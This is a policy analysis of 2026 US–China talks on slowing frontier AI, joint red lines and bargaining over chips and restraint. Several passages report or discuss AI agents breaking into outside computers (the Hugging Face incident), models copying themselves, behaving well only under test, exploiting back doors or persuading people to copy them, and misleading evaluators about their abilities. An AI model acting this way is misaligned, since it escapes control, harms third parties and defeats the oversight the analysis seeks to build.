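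Finally, Trump and Xi would issue a joint statement after their own meeting, affirming their concern about misalignment and loss of control and committing their governments to discussing pacing. The think tank thought that some of the groups able to work out how pacing would function might not try until a government showed interest. A statement could show that interest, but it would do little to show that either government was sincerely concerned, because either president could sign it and change nothing at home.

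### Why Beijing might want to talk

The think tank's first reason for expecting Chinese interest is that the Party wants to keep its power and legitimacy, a well-documented aim. Under Xi, the Party has cracked down on Tibetans, Uyghurs, rights activists and demonstrators in Hong Kong, all of whom it saw as political threats.

The think tank also argues that a rogue AI could cause chaos across China and so threaten the Party's rule. That is a reasonable inference, but the think tank did not quote a Chinese leader who has drawn it. Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen Yixin, the security minister, published an essay on AI risks that month which ranked threats to social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction.

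The think tank also suspects that Beijing fears American laboratories more than its own, though it presents this as a guess, using the words "likely" and "if true". The guess is sensible, because the July incidents happened at American companies and Chinese state television had singled out Anthropic for criticism. But Beijing would also have criticised Anthropic if it only wanted to embarrass a competitor.

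From this the think tank concluded that Beijing should be keenly interested in how Washington plans to limit the danger. It thought Xi was paying attention to this specific concern, and quoted a speech in which he called for AI to always remain under human control. The quoted passage is about AI in general and does not mention American laboratories, so it is evidence that Xi cares about control, but the think tank itself added the idea that he has American companies in mind.

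Even if the whole argument is right, it gives Beijing a reason to ask questions but not to slow its own laboratories. The think tank wanted to start a conversation, so it needed Beijing only to ask questions, and the weak form of the premise is enough for that.

Fear of American laboratories could also have worse results than silence. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A briefing that frightened Chinese officials without offering them any influence over American companies could encourage this thinking. This is a good reason to combine the briefing with the emergency line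 and the working group.

### Amodei's plan, and what he says about China

The best-known plan for slowing AI development comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also signed the July letter. As recently as January 2026, he argued that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). But on 12 September he called for a slower pace.

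In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the July attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. Neither reason involves China. He changed his mind about the danger, and did not say that Beijing had become more worried or more cooperative.

His plan has three steps:

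1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verification.

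Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He would go only so far without an agreement with China. As Bauschard summarised the argument, companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were eight months, American companies could spend eight months on extra safety work without falling behind. To slow down more, they would need China to slow down too.

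This reasoning explains why he combines safety talks with tougher technology controls. If China has fewer chips, the American lead is larger, and American companies have more time to be careful. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he described the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and applauded the new hotline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, listed three bills that he supports: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

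Amodei does not rely on the premise, and what he wrote about Chinese laboratories suggests the opposite. In a passage that Bauschard quoted, he predicted that Party-associated projects would take alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with his own essay, which describes serious incidents at OpenAI and milder ones at Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing believes the reverse. If both are right, each side regards the other's laboratories as reckless and will come to the talks expecting the other to do most of the slowing down.

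Beijing rejected the September essay within days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need Chinese cooperation, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

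Xiang described the plan accurately. Whether the plan is contradictory depends on what Beijing fears most. If it fears loss of control above everything, it might accept the chip limits and still cooperate on safety. But a government more afraid of falling behind would treat the safety talks as part of the effort to contain China, and the commerce ministry's reply fits that view better.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

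Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in the September talks, rejected the idea of slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. He had also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away from the United States on AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

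He was making the same prediction about Beijing that Amodei had made in January. He was also responding to a demand for a pause, which neither the July letter, Amodei, nor the think tank had made. The same logic could still apply to pacing, because a country that slows down a little while its rival doesn't will lose a little of its lead. Amodei's answer is that the United States has enough of a lead to give some up.

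The think tank read the remark in two ways. Bessent may have meant that a pause was impossible because China would not cooperate, in which case Chinese cooperation might change his mind, or he may have opposed slowing down whether or not China cooperated. His later statements don't show which reading is right. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that in October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but called greater cooperation with China desirable. By November, the dialogue he described covered model testing and incident alerts but included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

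The strongest evidence for Bessent's prediction is that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) took this as a rejection of slowing down, but Scott Singer thought it probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position. The ministry's response was also a poor test of what Beijing would agree to, because it was addressed to an American businessman who wanted to cut off China's chips. A private question from the US government, without that demand, might get a different answer.

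Bessent explains China's willingness to discuss AI differently, crediting it to the American lead, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词*, 2026). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). If the American lead is why China talks, its interest in talks is weak evidence that Beijing is worried and should fade as China catches up, which is a reason to keep the lead as large as possible. Singer expects roughly the opposite. He thinks Beijing may well change its position once Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models, which is more likely as those models get stronger. That would be a reason to keep asking Beijing for help.

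### What would count as slowing down

Even a willing Chinese government would need to know what it was agreeing to. Thorbecke called "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase", and the Center for American Progress conceded that the July letter had left the mechanisms undefined. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, listed some possible meanings: companies could agree to hold back at certain levels of capability, limit the computing power they devote to research, or shift resources from developing new systems to running existing ones. These measures would affect the two countries differently. A limit on computing power, for example, would probably hurt American companies more, because they have more of it.

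In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but failed in the details. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The objection is even stronger across a border, since an American regulator cannot fine a laboratory in Hangzhou.

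In his November essay, Amodei answered part of this criticism by calling for legislation, including a speed limit under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This rule is specific enough for a Chinese negotiator to accept or reject. But it applies to what companies do internally before a release, so each government would need a way to learn when a laboratory in the other country had started using a new model. Singer wrote that the science of verification is still in its infancy and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

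## Joint red lines for AI

A government that refuses to slow AI development could still accept a red line, because a red line forbids only one kind of act. A limit on the pace of development would affect nearly everything a frontier laboratory does. But most of the red lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed are one sentence long, and two governments could sign the same sentence but interpret it differently.

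### Four parts and one example

Two rival governments have to agree on what act a red line forbids, how much of it counts as a breach, how anyone would detect a breach, and what happens after one before they can apply it. One such red line could be that no AI model may copy itself to outside computers without permission.

A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the software that runs it. A capable model could replicate itself by copying that file to another machine or by training a new model to do the same things. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing, covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Including new systems creates another problem, because AI companies now routinely use models to help build the next ones, and only human permission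 separates this work from a breach.

Negotiators would therefore probably argue longest about the word "permission". If an engineer tells an agent to finish a job by whatever means it can, it is unclear whether the engineer has approved a copy. If the developer's permission is what counts, a company that releases an open model has arguably given permission to everyone. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Chinese negotiators would want to exempt downloaded copies, but the rule would then barely apply to Chinese models.

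The threshold is just as hard to set. The Beijing scientists wrote that no system should be "able to" copy itself, so a model breaches their line if it succeeds in a laboratory exercise, even if it has never tried to copy itself elsewhere. The governments could instead count only copies that run outside the lab. The strict version gives earlier warning but might ban models that people already use, while the loose version does nothing until a copy has escaped. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that 76 experts who discussed red lines privately in London in December 2025 met a similar difficulty with self-improvement. AI already helps to train AI, so any limit looks arbitrary. An arbitrary limit can still work, as speed limits do, and one that both governments accept would be more useful than a perfect one that they can't agree on.

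Detection would start with the developer, which can log large files leaving its network. The London participants also wanted companies that rent out computing power to keep logs, and governments to require disclosure of large AI workloads. They saw that detection could fail if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, found a back door in the machines it runs on, or persuaded a person to make the copy. Beijing would learn of an escape in California only if the company noticed it and someone passed the news on.

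CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security, recommends that governments set thresholds for intervention in advance. Companies could then take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking an agent's access or suspending it, and public authorities would handle anything beyond that. This works while the copy is on the developer's machines. If it is in a data centre in the other country, somebody there has to switch it off, so the agreement would have to specify how quickly one government must warn the other, and whether the other may treat the intrusion as an attack. CEPA notes that it is often hard to tell who is responsible for an agent's actions, and that governments already use proxies and false flags to hide their involvement. A clause excusing accidental escapes would also let them claim that a deliberate release was an accident.

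The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, shows why the wording of this red line matters. According to Tsinghua CISS, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack. The agents entered outside computers without permission. But if their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines and only their commands ran elsewhere, they did not copy themselves and so would not have crossed the line.

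### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Before the 2026 talks, the closest the two countries had come to a joint red line was one clause from a November 2024 summit in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, called it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. His *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) gives the American account.

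The agreement took more than a year to negotiate, which seems slow for a principle that hardly anyone disputes. Sullivan explained that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would mean Beijing taking a different position from Moscow.

An unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, helped bring about the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting also carried out a decision that Biden and Xi had made at their San Francisco summit in November 2023.

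It is less clear how much Geneva contributed to the nuclear statement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the statement as a product of that meeting, whereas Sullivan wrote that Geneva had no significant results, though it identified areas for further work. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second round never made it onto the agenda, and the official channel went unused until the two presidents agreed to restart it in May 2026.

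The statement sets out a principle but does not specify how far AI may go in detecting a launch, choosing targets or recommending a response before human control becomes a formality. An officer who has only a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation has little control. Neither government promised to show the other evidence of compliance, and the statement sets no penalty for a breach.

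The two governments had reasons to leave verification out. As MacCarthy and Schonander stressed, they were not trading one restraint for another, so neither needed proof of the other's conduct before keeping to its own policy. Verification would also have required opening nuclear command software to a rival. Sullivan doubts that arms control methods would work well for AI. Inspectors can detect and count missiles and warheads by their signatures, but they cannot count algorithms in the same way or discern everything a given algorithm can do.

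Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to add operational rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he thinks the two sides need red lines that both can accept. Those would supply the missing threshold. Some former US officials also see room for progress on nuclear risk. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former officials who had taken part in dialogues with China to rate twelve possible AI topics, ChinaTalk reported. Only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility. The sample was small and drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, but they know from experience how such talks fail. In November 2026 the two governments returned to a related issue and reached an understanding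 on the role of humans in military decisions.

The statement is weak evidence about Chinese fears. Beijing accepted some friction with Moscow, so it presumably saw some value in the declaration or in better relations with Washington. But a leader can insist on human authority over nuclear weapons without ever having considered models that escape their developers. Beijing could therefore have agreed to the statement without worrying about loss of control at all, let alone worrying more than Washington.

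### What scientists and campaigners proposed

Scientists had gone much further eight months earlier. On 10 and 11 March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, gathered in Beijing. The AI Safety in China newsletter counted 24 signers of the resulting statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They proposed five red lines:

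- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** a system may copy or improve itself only if people expressly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
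- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Unlike the other red lines, the one on deception protects the means of detecting breaches of the others, because a model that can hide its abilities makes every other test unreliable. The list's weakness is that it uses the vague words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" where it needs thresholds. Whether the Hugging Face incident crossed the cyberattack line, for example, depends on what counts as a serious loss.

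The scientists knew the list was only a start, and they included an enforcement plan in their statement. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. An international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met a common standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines.

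IDAIS participants returned to enforcement that September, spending three days on it in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers make their case to their own country's authorities. An international body could later set standards for verifying that each country enforces the rules. This arrangement is more acceptable in Beijing because Americans would not inspect China, but it requires evidence that developers may be unable to produce if models behave differently when tested.

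The Beijing plan relies on the concession claim as well as the weak form of the premise, because registration, audits and the threat of losing export markets would all burden China. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm. That supports the weak form, but it is weak evidence for the concession claim, because officials can praise a statement by scientists without committing their government to anything.

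The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, took the idea to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. That left them about fifteen months, while Biden and Xi had needed more than a year to agree on a single clause. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed the call. Chinese signatories include Yao, Xue, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of AI. Those from American companies include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

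The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Its examples cover ways people should not use AI and ways AI systems should not behave. The uses include lethal weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and AI that poses as a human. The behaviours include the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

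The campaign would prohibit governments from delegating nuclear launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. It describes this as a principle that the United States and China have already agreed, but the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The campaign argues that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that governments can agree on, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. This argument applies equally to Beijing and Washington, whichever worries more. It supports the weak form, and it may be enough for a line that neither government wants to cross. Robust enforcement would require more, because a government would have to accept outside checks on its companies, and for that the campaign also needs the concession claim.

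### Triolo's crisis mechanism

Paul Triolo's 2026 proposal is for the two governments alone. He thought their new dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and use it to define red lines in five areas, which MacCarthy and Schonander quoted:

- cyber operations that use AI
- biosecurity
- autonomous military escalation
- theft of AI models
- use of AI by third parties and non-state actors

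Triolo combined prohibitions with a channel for dealing with breaches, which the scientists' list lacks. Godek and Elmgren's proposal for a standing dialogue on incidents overlaps with his but concentrates on regular meetings and procedures rather than on what the two sides should forbid.

Kimmel fears that a crisis channel could go unanswered after an AI incident in a tense political moment. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link that the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

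Loss of control is not one of Triolo's five subjects, although an escaped model could come up under cyber operations or military escalation. For the mechanism to work, Beijing would need to fear terrorists, hackers or an accidental war, and some Chinese experts clearly do. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, for example, warned in May 2026 that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. So the mechanism depends on even less than the weak form of the premise, which is about loss of control. Model theft differs from the other subjects because it is a grievance between the two countries rather than a danger they share. Any red line on it would immediately raise the dispute over distillation.

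### Beijing's terms

Chinese experts and state media have also said what kind of red lines they would reject. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong set out the principles of reciprocity, boundaries and openness in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026).

She used reciprocity to mean that neither country should write the standards while the other submits to inspection. The two countries could compare how they classify risks, report incidents and test models, and China could support compatible formats for test results. But China could not accept one country's own test results as an international standard, or "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters.

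Cai's second principle would limit discussion to cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, critical infrastructure and red lines in nuclear command. She did not want security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. Openness means bringing in the United Nations, standards bodies and developing countries, so that a few technological powers do not set the rules for everyone.

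Cai's terms allow a red line on self-copying but rule out some ways of checking compliance. An inspector who cannot examine a model's weights has to rely on outside tests, company logs and reported incidents. The Beijing scientists' plan might still work under these terms, because its international audit would examine a country's regulations rather than its models, but a stricter scheme with foreign inspectors inside laboratories would not.

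On 30 August 2026, shortly before the planned September talks, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic that set two harsher conditions. The parties must jointly distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States must first prove that its rules bind American companies. According to the post, Washington should investigate firms such as Anthropic, publish the rules they use to identify users, and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict releases and disclose risks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) noted that officials often use the account to signal policy thinking.

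Any red line would need to distinguish threats from competition, so the demand for that distinction is reasonable. The demand also gives Beijing a veto, because a joint red line does not exist until China agrees where to draw it.

The Center for American Progress argued that Washington had already met most of the second condition. It cited state attorneys general's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and the federal limits on some American releases. This is a fair reply to the charge that American companies face no rules, but "most" is an overstatement. The audits are more than a year away, it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating anyone, and the federal rules for frontier models were still secret.

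The complaints against Anthropic were about surveillance, data sent abroad and American hegemony. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Chinese officials worried that someone might use Mythos as a weapon against China. That is a fear of Americans who control powerful AI. It gives Beijing a motive to restrain American companies but is poor evidence that Beijing fears a system that nobody controls.

### Too little trust, and too little precision

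MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to leave red lines for later assumes that regular contact can build trust, which others doubt. When Semafor asked about an AI channel with Beijing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that he expected theft of intellectual property. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warns American officials to avoid formal frameworks, binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs", which would rule out three of the four parts of a working red line. The institute worries that the United States would constrain itself while its competitor did not.

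The usual reply is that rivals make agreements because they distrust each other. The Center for American Progress wrote that talks require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and Sullivan noted that the superpowers signed arms control agreements at the height of the Cold War. In their May article, MacCarthy and Schonander themselves recalled that American and Soviet experts had worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and the exchange of missile data, which let each government check on the other without having to take its word.

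The reply depends on methods of checking compliance, and for AI these are still poor. The objection is therefore strong against a red line that a government could gain from crossing in secret, such as a ban on letting models improve themselves. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, because neither government would gain from breaking it. Negotiators could start with that kind of ban before the two governments trust each other.

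Vagueness is a harder objection to answer, because governments can often agree only on vague wording. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking with the intent of helping its companies. Kimmel described the pledge as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The European think tank interface finds that the United Nations norms for state behaviour in cyberspace also often lack the clarity and enforcement needed to prevent irresponsible conduct. The Global Call gives as an example a prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which it says all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted. China is a member, and the Center for American Progress describes it as the top exporter of surveillance equipment.

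Defenders of a vague declaration can call it a first step. Sullivan valued the nuclear statement mainly because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing. This benefit comes from the negotiation rather than from any limit on AI, and it fades if nobody adds the missing parts. One way to add them is to define breaches by harm that outsiders can observe, as the think tank interface does with seven "red flags" for state hacking, one of which is physical injury. For AI, negotiators could replace "serious financial losses" with a specific sum of money. However, a line based on harm applies only after somebody has suffered it.

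The London participants suggested drawing precise wording from another source, the limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have already published in their safety policies. Regulators could begin by measuring whether the companies keep to them. If Washington did this, it would also partly meet Beijing's demand that American rules bind American firms. But the participants expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, arguing that everyone gains if their side wins the AI race. Such exemptions would remove military and intelligence work from the agreement, and this is where each government distrusts the other most.

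## Using Chinese concern as a bargaining lever

A proposal for a red line or a slower pace gives a reluctant government no particular reason to sign. Advocates of leverage want Washington to provide one, and they propose three different bargains.

| Bargain | What Washington gives | What Washington gets | Why Chinese worry should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a technological lead | Eventually, modest limits on American AI | Chinese limits that Beijing is afraid to break | Beijing will accept more in order to gain some control over AI it fears |
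| Payment | Advanced chips or access to markets | Testing, safety research or limits on releasing models | Beijing partly wants these measures anyway, so it will do more for the same payment |
| Restraint | The chance to build the most powerful systems first | The same restraint from China | Beijing will give up more to stop a project it considers dangerous |

In the first and third bargains, fear of Americans with powerful AI would serve just as well as fear of loss of control.

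### Pressing from a lead

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* called for "maximum pressure" on chips alongside narrow talks about safety. McGuire had led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council staff and earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

He thinks fear of falling further behind the United States shapes Beijing's AI policy far more than fear of terrorists with dangerous models does, and he does not mention loss of control. As long as China believes it can close the gap, which he put at eight months, it will refuse any limit that might keep it behind and will use safety talks to ask for chips.

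McGuire would therefore widen the American lead in AI. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, smuggle others, rent them through the cloud, and use American tools to make their own. He estimated that much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. If the Chinese government saw itself falling behind and regarded American AI as a grave danger to its security, it would probably welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on American models. It would have to accept limits too, and McGuire expects it to comply because Americans with better AI could catch it cheating and retaliate.

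McGuire would keep export controls off the agenda and tighten them regardless of how the talks went, so the plan is not linkage in the strict sense. It relies on Beijing's fear of American power rather than of runaway AI.

It is less clear why Washington would keep its side of the bargain. With a two-year lead, it would have less reason than today to limit its own companies, although McGuire could answer that it would still want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Some Chinese observers are pessimistic. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has taken part in Track II talks, argues that the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. If so, a wider lead would make Beijing more eager to sign and Washington less so.

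McGuire also wrote that nobody could verify an agreement made today. He expects superior American models to solve this later, but does not explain how they would find a training run that China wanted to hide.

Commentators disagree about whether Washington can widen its lead at all. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire estimated that Huawei would make at most about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. He said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, by Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse in two years. His host and colleague, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, replied that Chinese laboratories were nevertheless only three to six months behind. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* takes a middle position, arguing that the controls have slowed China's progress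 but only postpone its catching up. If so, American leverage is temporary, and putting off serious negotiation until the lead has grown could mean starting after that leverage is gone.

Bessent gave a short version of the same theory when he explained China's willingness to talk by saying "we are in the lead," in the headline of CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that during the May summit he also wanted to "roll out" American practices and values to the world.

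An American lead may explain why China agrees to talk, but Bessent was describing a protocol on best practices, which limits neither country. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little. The Geopolitechs writer instead explained American interest in talks by the shrinking of that lead. Stanford's AI Index had put the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. If China would soon have models as dangerous as Claude Mythos, American controls on such models would achieve little unless China had controls too. Both explanations could be true, since they concern different governments' motives, but only Bessent's implies that Washington has the stronger bargaining position.

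### Paying with chips

After the Geneva meeting in May 2024, The Diplomat published a proposal for China to put substantial resources into red-teaming inspections and alignment research in return for access to the advanced chips it needed. Washington justified its export controls partly by the danger of unsafe or misused AI, so a credible Chinese commitment to reducing that danger would, the article argued, remove many of the reasons for the controls. The article also argued that this work would not necessarily speed up China's strongest models, which worried Washington most.

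The same chips can run safety tests or train stronger models, so Washington would have to check how China used the ones it bought. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one way to do this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre would keep a record of everything its chips did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work at a facility both sides trusted and compare the results. The data centre would then have to show that any unaccounted chip-hours were too few to hide a large training run. Scher and Thiergart judged the whole task difficult, and most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research.

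The Diplomat's article itself raised a political difficulty. On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, including a fourfold increase in the duty on electric cars. These tariffs had nothing to do with unsafe AI, so even if China met every safety condition, Washington could still refuse to sell.

The proposal does not assume that Beijing is frightened. The article called China's stance on AI risk the least clear of any major player's, and suggested that China might be unwilling to accept safety measures that slowed it down. The chips were meant to overcome that reluctance. If Beijing were more worried, it would mind the safety work less and accept fewer chips in return, but there would also be less reason to offer them. If Beijing would test its models for help with pathogens anyway, then giving it chips in return for those tests achieves nothing. Offering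 chips makes sense only for measures that Beijing wants a little, but not enough to adopt without them.

Mallaby supported the export controls in 2023 but changed his mind after eight days in China and about 30 conversations, in which people kept bringing up AI safety unprompted. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that he would not drop the controls unilaterally, but that loosening them could be a "sweetener" for an agreement. Both governments would agree to review models before release and to prevent companies from publishing the most powerful ones for anyone to download.

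Mallaby thinks China will probably restrict such models at home for its own reasons, since a tool for breaking into computers threatens Chinese networks too. When his interviewer asked why a deal would then be necessary, Mallaby answered that China might keep a dangerous model from its own citizens but still be willing to let companies export an open version, which would cause trouble mainly in the West. On this reasoning, China's own worry would lead it to restrict the models at home, and it would receive the chips in exchange for restricting exports.

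He readily admitted that his evidence of Chinese worry is slight. The translator of his book's Chinese edition warned him that safety was a concern discussed among elites, and that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate AI development.

Mallaby thinks Washington would give up little by loosening the chip controls, because they hold China back by only about six months. But if so, their removal may not be worth much to Beijing either. McGuire believes the controls are the biggest constraint on Chinese AI, as Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly said. That would make the chips a strong bargaining offer, but it is also why he refuses to offer them.

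Washington has already traded some of its bargaining leverage for money. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% share of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. The deal included no safety commitments. Beijing then showed little interest. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to China's reduced urgency as it pushed to make its own chips. In September, IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary therefore saw no need to relax controls further.

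By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China amid Beijing's own import restrictions. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reported Trump's suggestion that China might get Blackwell, a more advanced chip, in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better. So Beijing was turning down the chips on offer, and Washington did not want to sell the more advanced ones that Beijing might accept. Even if Trump changed his mind, he would have to deal with Congress, where a House committee had advanced a range of export control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*.

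### Offering restraint

In July 2025, Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, appealed to Trump's picture of himself as a peacemaker in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). The article adopts Mark Beall's distinction between two AI races. Hausenloy wanted the United States to compete hard in the race to use AI for such things as drug discovery and drone warfare. In the race to superintelligence, he wanted a deal with China under which nobody would finish. Washington and Beijing would each give up the chance to get there first.

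Hausenloy suggested that Trump use both a threat and an incentive. The threat was targeted cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the ban. Americans would find these data centres by their enormous power consumption, with location trackers on AI chips as a second check.

The carrot consists of signs of Chinese concern rather than anything Washington would hand over: academics' warnings of existential risk, a Central Committee report that listed AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and an ambassador's remark that without cooperation the world might open "Pandora's box". Hausenloy assumed that Beijing already wants the ban and that American restraint would therefore be enough of a reward. These signs support the weak form of the premise, but they do not show that Beijing would renounce superintelligence, which is a very strong version of the concession claim.

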